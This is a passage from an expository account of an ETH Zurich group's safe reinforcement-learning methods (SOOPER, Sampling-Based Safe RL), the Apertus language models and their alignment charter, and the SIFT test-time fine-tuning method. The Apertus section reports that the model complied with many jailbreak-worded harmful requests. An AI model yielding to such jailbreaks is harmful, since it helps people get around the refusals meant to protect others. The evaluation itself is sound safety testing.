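$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t}\eta^k c(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{cost so far}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta^t\, Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{pessimistic future cost}} \;<\; \bar c,$$

where $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the prior policy from then on. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, a discounted future cost of 5 makes 9, so the new policy continues. A future cost of 6.5 makes 10.5, so the prior takes over and stays in control for the rest of the episode.

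An action passes the check only if taking it and then immediately handing over to the prior policy is expected to fit the budget. So when the next proposed action fails, it is not too late to hand over. SafeMDP needed a safe route back from every state, whereas SOOPER needs only a policy that can finish the episode from wherever the machine is.

Finding the worst plausible model exactly would take too much computation, so SOOPER uses the average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step. The penalty in the proof can be very large. With $\eta = 0.99$, two state dimensions, a confidence multiplier of 2, a noise level of 0.1, and costs and kernel values of at most 1, it is about 4,800 times the model's uncertainty, so an uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step adds nearly 5 to the estimated cost. In a simulated task, Wendl and colleagues found that larger penalties kept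 costs reliably within the budget, while smaller ones led to more reward.

### Why simulated runs end at the handover

SOOPER trains the new policy in its learned model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated run ends when the prior policy would have taken over on the real machine. The new policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have collected from there.

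Suppose a race car could earn a further reward of 50 by cutting between two obstacles, 35 by taking a longer route that never triggers the handover, or 20 if the prior finishes the run. If the shortcut triggers the handover at once, its simulated run ends with 20, so the longer route is the better choice even without an explicit penalty for cost. As better data lower the pessimistic estimates, the shortcut may pass the check and become worth 50. Ending simulated runs at the handover turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that standard reinforcement-learning software can solve. In an experiment without these endings, the policy kept incurring high costs on two tasks because its training didn't account for when the prior would take over.

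The simulated reward also includes a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which expands the range of safe behavior while the machine works on its task. SOOPER therefore doesn't need ActSafe's separate exploration stage, and Wendl and colleagues could bound the regret over all $N$ episodes by a quantity of order $\gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$. For average regret to vanish, the information gain $\gamma$ must grow more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$. This condition is stricter than GP-UCB's, so the result covers fewer kernels.

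### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The simulated tests used five tasks in which the prior had been trained with the wrong physics. For example, the race car's training simulator left out the interaction between tires and ground. To make the priors cautious, the researchers varied the simulator's physical parameters and added cost wherever the variants' predictions of the next state differed. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, with five random seeds per task and costs averaged over 128 runs at a time. It matched or beat every competing method that also did so.

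SOOPER also stayed safe when the researchers disturbed the controls by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the priors had not been exposed to such disturbances. Another test halved the size of the target a robot had to reach, from 0.3 to 0.15. Starting from a policy that could reach the larger target, SOOPER learned faster than a method that used the same starting policy but only braked when in danger. Versions that learned their new policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. A good prior evidently helps with learning as well as preventing accidents, so results like these depend on having one.

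The researchers tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car, steered 60 times a second, that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the physics of driving. In five repetitions, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout learning. The researchers repeated the experiment with a prior policy learned from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved without violating the constraint.

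### Sampling-Based Safe RL

A penalty large enough to cover the worst case can make a method overly cautious, and an exploration bonus needs tuning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, including Wendl and As, May 2026) proposes replacing both.

The method draws $M$ random functions from the GP, each a possible model of how the machine moves. After every episode, it clips these functions to the latest confidence intervals and searches for the policy with the highest expected reward under the average model, subject to two conditions. The policy's expected cost must be at most $\bar c - \Delta$ under all $M$ sampled models, and the uncertainty it is expected to encounter must reach a set minimum.

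The first condition provides safety. With enough samples, at least one will probably be within a small distance $\zeta$ of the real machine everywhere. A policy that meets the reduced budget on all samples meets it on that one, and the margin $\Delta$ covers the difference between that sample and the real machine.

The second condition drives exploration. It has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already yields enough information. Exploration stops once no safe policy can satisfy the condition, because there is then little left to learn about any of them. For suitably smooth kernels, Vignola and colleagues proved that exploration stops after finitely many episodes and that the final policy is near-optimal among those the method can reach. Like SafeOpt, the method may miss a better region that it cannot reach through safe steps.

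### How many samples are enough?

For $d$ state dimensions and a failure probability of $\delta$, the proof requires

$$M \;\ge\; \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\left(1 - e^{-d\,(B^2/2 + \varphi(\zeta))}\right)}.$$

The small-ball exponent $\varphi(\zeta)$ measures how rarely a random function stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. An exponent of 3 means a probability of $e^{-3}$, about 5%. The real function may not be near zero, and allowing for this with an RKHS norm bound of $B = 2$ multiplies the probability by $e^{-2}$. This gives $e^{-5}$ for each state dimension and $e^{-10}$ for two, so about one sample in 22,000 is close to the real function. It takes about 66,000 samples to have a 95% probability of getting at least one that close.

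Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in the GP experiments. Under the formula, 30 samples would have a 0.14% chance of including a close one in this example. Raising $B$ to 3 would increase the required number of samples to 9.8 million, and seven state dimensions with $B = 2$ would require nearly $5 \times 10^{15}$.

An exponent of 3 may itself be optimistic, because the safety margin is

$$\Delta = \zeta\sqrt{d}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

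where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the noise level. With 50 steps, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, keeping the margin down to 1 requires a $\zeta$ of about 0.00003. Random functions rarely come that close to a given one, so the exponent would probably be well above 3.

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice. That is plausible, since a policy can be safe on the real machine even if no sample resembles the machine everywhere. But the evidence that 30 samples are enough comes from experiments, and the theorem does not cover so few.

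### Pendulum, cart-pole and race car

Two of the simulated tests used GPs. One task was to swing up a pendulum while limiting its speed, and the other was to swing up a pole on a cart while keeping the cart near the center. Over five seeds, the method met the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the constraint in both tasks, so using even 30 samples made the method safer. On the pendulum, the method also learned faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

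These tests used a sampling shortcut that the theory does not allow, drawing fresh randomness at every step instead of following one function throughout. In a separate comparison, the sampling method described in the theory earned similar rewards, also without violations, but again with 30 samples.

The race car was the same kind used in the SOOPER experiments. Each observation combined several recent measurements and commands, 45 numbers in total, to compensate for delays. GPs are hard to use with that many inputs, so the researchers used five neural networks that each predicted how the car would move. They first trained the networks on 25,000 real steps recorded with a safe but conservative policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes. In three repetitions, it improved on the initial policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that averaged the networks' cost estimates incurred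 higher costs. Three repetitions are few, but simulated tests with 25 runs per task showed the same pattern, and the method also earned more reward than SOOPER in those tests.

### Limits of the guarantees

In both SOOPER and Sampling-Based Safe RL, the budget limits expected cost. With a budget of 10, a policy is acceptable if it has zero cost in 19 of 20 runs and a cost of 200 in the other. The probability in the theorems is that the expected cost stays within the budget, so a single run can still exceed it. On the race car, the cost of hitting a tire was the energy of the collision, and the budget of 15 in the later experiments deliberately allowed light contact.

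A guarantee in expectation is reasonable for a bumped tire but not for a crash that destroys the machine. Murali and colleagues object that such a guarantee is insufficient where a single violation can do damage. Their method certifies every state visited, with high probability, but it requires a finite set of states and advance knowledge of where each action leads. Both of the group's 2026 papers list constraints on individual states as future work.

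Learning also has to start from a safe policy. Sampling-Based Safe RL needs one that stays below the budget by a margin under every model considered possible at the start. SOOPER's proof makes a stronger assumption, that from every state the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget. A simulator can supply such a policy only if someone knows how wrong the simulator might be. If the real machine lies outside the assumed range, the prior policy may be unsafe, and handing control to it no longer helps. The RKHS norm bound, already a problem for SafeOpt, is also used here, as a limit on how far the machine's behavior can depart from the initial model.

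Both methods learn in episodes and need the machine returned to a starting position after each one. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, treat resetting as a separate assumption. Resetting a real system often takes substantial resources or manual work and may be possible only from certain states. A chemical reactor, for example, may be resettable only before an irreversible reaction begins. Their method therefore learns both the probability of staying safe and the probability of being able to reset, and tries only controls for which both are high.

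On the race car, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, but networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Its safety theorem assumes that the true behavior lies inside the model's error bars, which nobody has proved for these networks. Vignola and colleagues state that their neural version is a heuristic and that the GP theorems do not cover it. The evidence for safety on hardware is therefore experimental. It comes from eight repetitions with simulator-based or recorded priors in the main experiments and five more in SOOPER's repeat with recorded data.

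## The ETH AI Center, Apertus and the group's work on language models

The ETH AI Center, a university-wide research center with Krause as its founding chairman, helped fund Sampling-Based Safe RL. Vignola and colleagues credit the center with a doctoral fellowship for Manish Prajapat, a postdoctoral fellowship for Bruce Lee, and funding for Yarden As, who also worked on ActSafe and SOOPER.

The center opened in October 2020 with 29 core professors from seven departments, according to *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020) by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers that the center was to join. The center's executive director was Alexander Ilic, an entrepreneur who had run the Swiss branch of the augmented-reality company Magic Leap. ETH Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021) reports about 102 professors from all 16 departments, and by 2025 there were more than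 120. Some of the growth may come from a broader way of counting, since the figure of 29 covered only core members.

It is less clear who chairs the center in late 2026. INSAIT's undated biography, *Prof. Andreas Krause*, lists Krause as the center's chair and as academic co-director of the Swiss Data Science Center. The Swiss Data Science Center now lists him among its alumni, so the biography is out of date on at least that point. The biography also lists him as a Max Planck Fellow at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and as an ELLIS Fellow.

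The center aims to promote "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI systems", according to ETH Zurich's *ETH AI Center Post-Doc Fellowships 2026* (2025). It does this mainly through fellowships. Postdoctoral fellows propose their own project and work for about two years under two supervisors from different fields, who have equal say. Private donors paid for the early fellowships.

The slogan covers very different kinds of work. According to the ETH Foundation, one fellow, Afra Amini, studied why language models are biased against certain groups or behave differently in certain languages. Others have worked on construction robots and on making education more personal and accessible. Safe exploration is "trustworthy" in the narrow sense that it respects a written limit. Amini's problem is harder to put in that form because nobody has a mathematical function that measures prejudice.

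### The Swiss AI Initiative

The center and its counterpart at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, are also the two bodies behind the Swiss AI Initiative, which started in December 2023. A steering committee sets the initiative's direction and decides who gets its resources. ETH AI Center and EPFL AI Center's *Organization* lists three voting members each from Zurich and Lausanne, including Krause. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) has an observer on the committee. Its supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia Grace-Hopper processors, far more than a university group could buy.

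The initiative's best-known product is Apertus (Latin for "open"), a family of language models that EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released in September 2025. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data is not in English.

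Krause's part in Apertus was limited. He and Ilic are two of the twelve advisors named in the report. Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH led the project. Krause has a closer link to it through Ido Hakimi, a member of the core team who has also worked with him on the fine-tuning method described below.

### What is open about Apertus

Many models described as open are only open-weight, meaning anyone can download the finished model but not the data or code that produced it. The Apertus team also released the training code, the scripts that rebuild the training data, checkpoints from the middle of training, and the evaluation tools, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on.

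That exposes the choice of data to more criticism, and the team was strict about what it used. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web, so sites whose owners had opted out only recently were removed from the earlier data too. They also filtered out toxic text and personal information.

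The Apertus developers used a variant of the Goldfish objective to keep the models from reciting their training texts. A model normally learns to predict every next token. Under this objective, it isn't trained to predict some of the tokens, so it departs from the original text when reproducing a passage. A calculation on the 50 preceding tokens determines whether a token is skipped, so exact copies of a passage always have the same tokens skipped, however often they appear.

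The team tested this by planting passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data, some of them 128 times. On average, the models' continuations resembled the originals no more than they resembled the continuations of books that weren't planted. Of 10,672 passages, 22 were clear failures, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these texts with different line breaks. Line breaks affect which words are skipped, so a word skipped in one copy is visible in another, and the models can learn the whole text from the copies combined.

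### Alignment and the Swiss AI Charter

After ordinary instruction training, the team adjusted the models with a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). For each prompt, the model writes ten responses and a separate model scores them. QRPO then replaces the raw score of a response with its rank $R$, the share of those ten responses that score no higher. Its loss is zero when the new model $\pi$ and the old model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ satisfy

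$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{R/\tau}}{\tau\,(e^{1/\tau}-1)},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behavior. The team's settings give an average $\tau$ of about 0.03. At that value, the best of the ten responses should become 33 times as likely as before, the second best 1.2 times, and the third only 0.04 times. So the target is steep, although training need not reach it.

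For most prompts, an existing reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 scored the responses. The team thought this model unsuitable for political and moral questions, where people in different countries want different things. For those questions, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B then graded responses against the charter from 1 to 9. The article on human agency forbids the AI to develop interests of its own, including "any form of self-preservation or power-seeking".

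Both graders are open-weight at best, so an auditor can inspect Apertus's training data but not the graders'. For controversial topics, Apertus's developers used a Chinese company's model to interpret the Swiss charter.

The team also asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, at least 92.6% agreed with each one. This is weaker support than it looks, because it is hard to object to accuracy or courtesy in the abstract, and the survey didn't ask whether people agreed with the grades that Qwen gave to actual responses. Respondents also ranked the articles, which is more informative because they had to choose between them. Verified facts and sound reasoning ranked well ahead, while collective decision-making, the most recognizably Swiss of the articles, ranked low.

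### Performance and safety tests

The table compares the larger Apertus model with two other fully open models, OLMo 2 and EuroLLM, and with two open-weight models of similar size. MMLU tests general knowledge, INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, and MATH consists of competition problems. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, so lower scores are better. All figures are percentages from Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

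| Model | MMLU | INCLUDE | MATH | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 58.2 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 52.9 | 44.3 | 22.5 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 65.3 | 53.7 | 38.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 71.9 | 60.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 10.6 |

Apertus leads the fully open models on regional knowledge, as its designers intended. It also translated Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, better than Llama 3.3 did. In mathematics it was far behind, even by the standards of 2025. The team points out that most of the other models had extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Apertus did not have.

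The HarmBench figure combines two kinds of request with very different results. Apertus 70B complied with 10.3% of plain harmful requests, but with 36.2% of those that used a jailbreak, a wording people had devised to get around a model's refusals. The team did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks. It reasoned that anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so whoever runs the model as a service has to add the protection. That is a fair description of open weights, but an organization that installs Apertus as it comes gets a model that is easy to jailbreak.

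Another gap is that the multilingual safety test did not cover most of the 1,811 languages in the training data. The team ran it in 12 languages and found similar results in all of them, which is reassuring for those languages. In the crime category, the larger model's severity scores ranged from 38 to 44, with English at 39. The team also tried the models by hand on topics including weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in rare languages, and found nothing that it thought should delay the release.

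Since September 2026, people have been able to choose version 1.5 of Apertus in Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss company Proton. According to *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), conversations stay encrypted, but users can volunteer anonymous feedback on a response, which Proton passes on to the researchers. The researchers have not had feedback from real use before. It will come from people who picked a privacy-focused assistant and chose to comment, so it may not represent well the wider public that the charter was written for.

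### Choosing what a model should read before it answers

The group's own research on language models goes back to Krause's old question of which measurements are worth taking. A language model normally stops learning when training ends. In test-time fine-tuning, the model trains briefly on a few texts chosen for each question before answering it, and the quality of the answer depends heavily on which texts are chosen.

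The usual choice is nearest-neighbor retrieval. A computer turns the question and every stored text into vectors and takes the texts whose vectors are closest to the question's. Suppose somebody asks at what temperature water boils in Zermatt. The closest texts may be five near-identical descriptions of Zermatt that all give its altitude but don't explain how altitude affects boiling. The method scores each text separately, so it doesn't take into account that the second description adds almost nothing to the first.

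Hübotter, Bongni, Hakimi and Krause (2024) deal with this in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*. Their method, SIFT, treats each text as a measurement and uses the GP variance formula to estimate how uncertain the model would still be about the question $x^*$ after training on it. If $X_n$ is the set of texts chosen so far, the next one is

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\min_{x}\; \sigma^2_{X_n \cup \{x\}}(x^*).$$

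Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 and the initial variance is 1. Two copies of the Zermatt description each have a kernel value of 0.8 with the question, and a text on boiling points has 0.5 with the question and 0 with the description. The first description lowers the variance to 0.42. Adding its copy lowers it only to 0.39, whereas adding the text on boiling points lowers it to 0.19. Nearest-neighbor retrieval would select the copy because it has the higher kernel value with the question, while SIFT selects the text on boiling points because it lowers the variance more. This is the sensor-placement problem with texts in place of sensors, except that only the variance at one location, the question, matters.

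Aiming at a known target in this way is called transductive active learning. In *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues proved that, under regularity conditions, such rules reduce uncertainty about the target to the lowest level that the accessible data allow. The theory covers targets that cannot be sampled themselves, so it is also useful for safe optimization, where the target may be a setting outside the safe set.

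SIFT consistently beat nearest-neighbor retrieval on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, with little extra computation. Its uncertainty estimates also predicted how much fine-tuning would help on a given question, so the method can use less computation when the expected gain is small.

Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, again including Hakimi and Krause, extended the idea in *Learning on the Job* (2025). The model picks practice problems relevant to its target task and trains on them by reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose from 40% to 62% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 28% to 43% on a set of programming contests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain there is six or seven problems.

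None of this carries a safety guarantee, but a badly chosen text leads only to a poor answer. Like the group's other GP methods, SIFT depends on a good kernel, which here means the vectors that represent the texts. If two texts with different content have similar vectors, SIFT will treat one as redundant.

### Public statements, LatticeFlow and former members

When the AI center opened in 2020, Krause called reliability and interpretability "essential to AI research" and connected them with "highly relevant questions about the social impact and ethics of AI", ELLIS reported. He also gave an economic reason, saying that "widespread acceptance is a key competitive advantage". His argument is about whether people will trust AI in fields such as health and transport, not about AI escaping human control. In 2023 he joined the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 2024 final report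 called for an international scientific panel on AI.

Krause also co-founded LatticeFlow, an ETH spin-off that works on what Falling Walls calls "robust and trustworthy AI". David Lindner, a former doctoral student in the group, moved to Google DeepMind to work on AI safety. In 2021, he and Krause had published a method for learning what a person wants by asking questions. It asks questions that help identify the best policy among the plausible candidates, and skips those that would only add to what it knows about the person's preferences.
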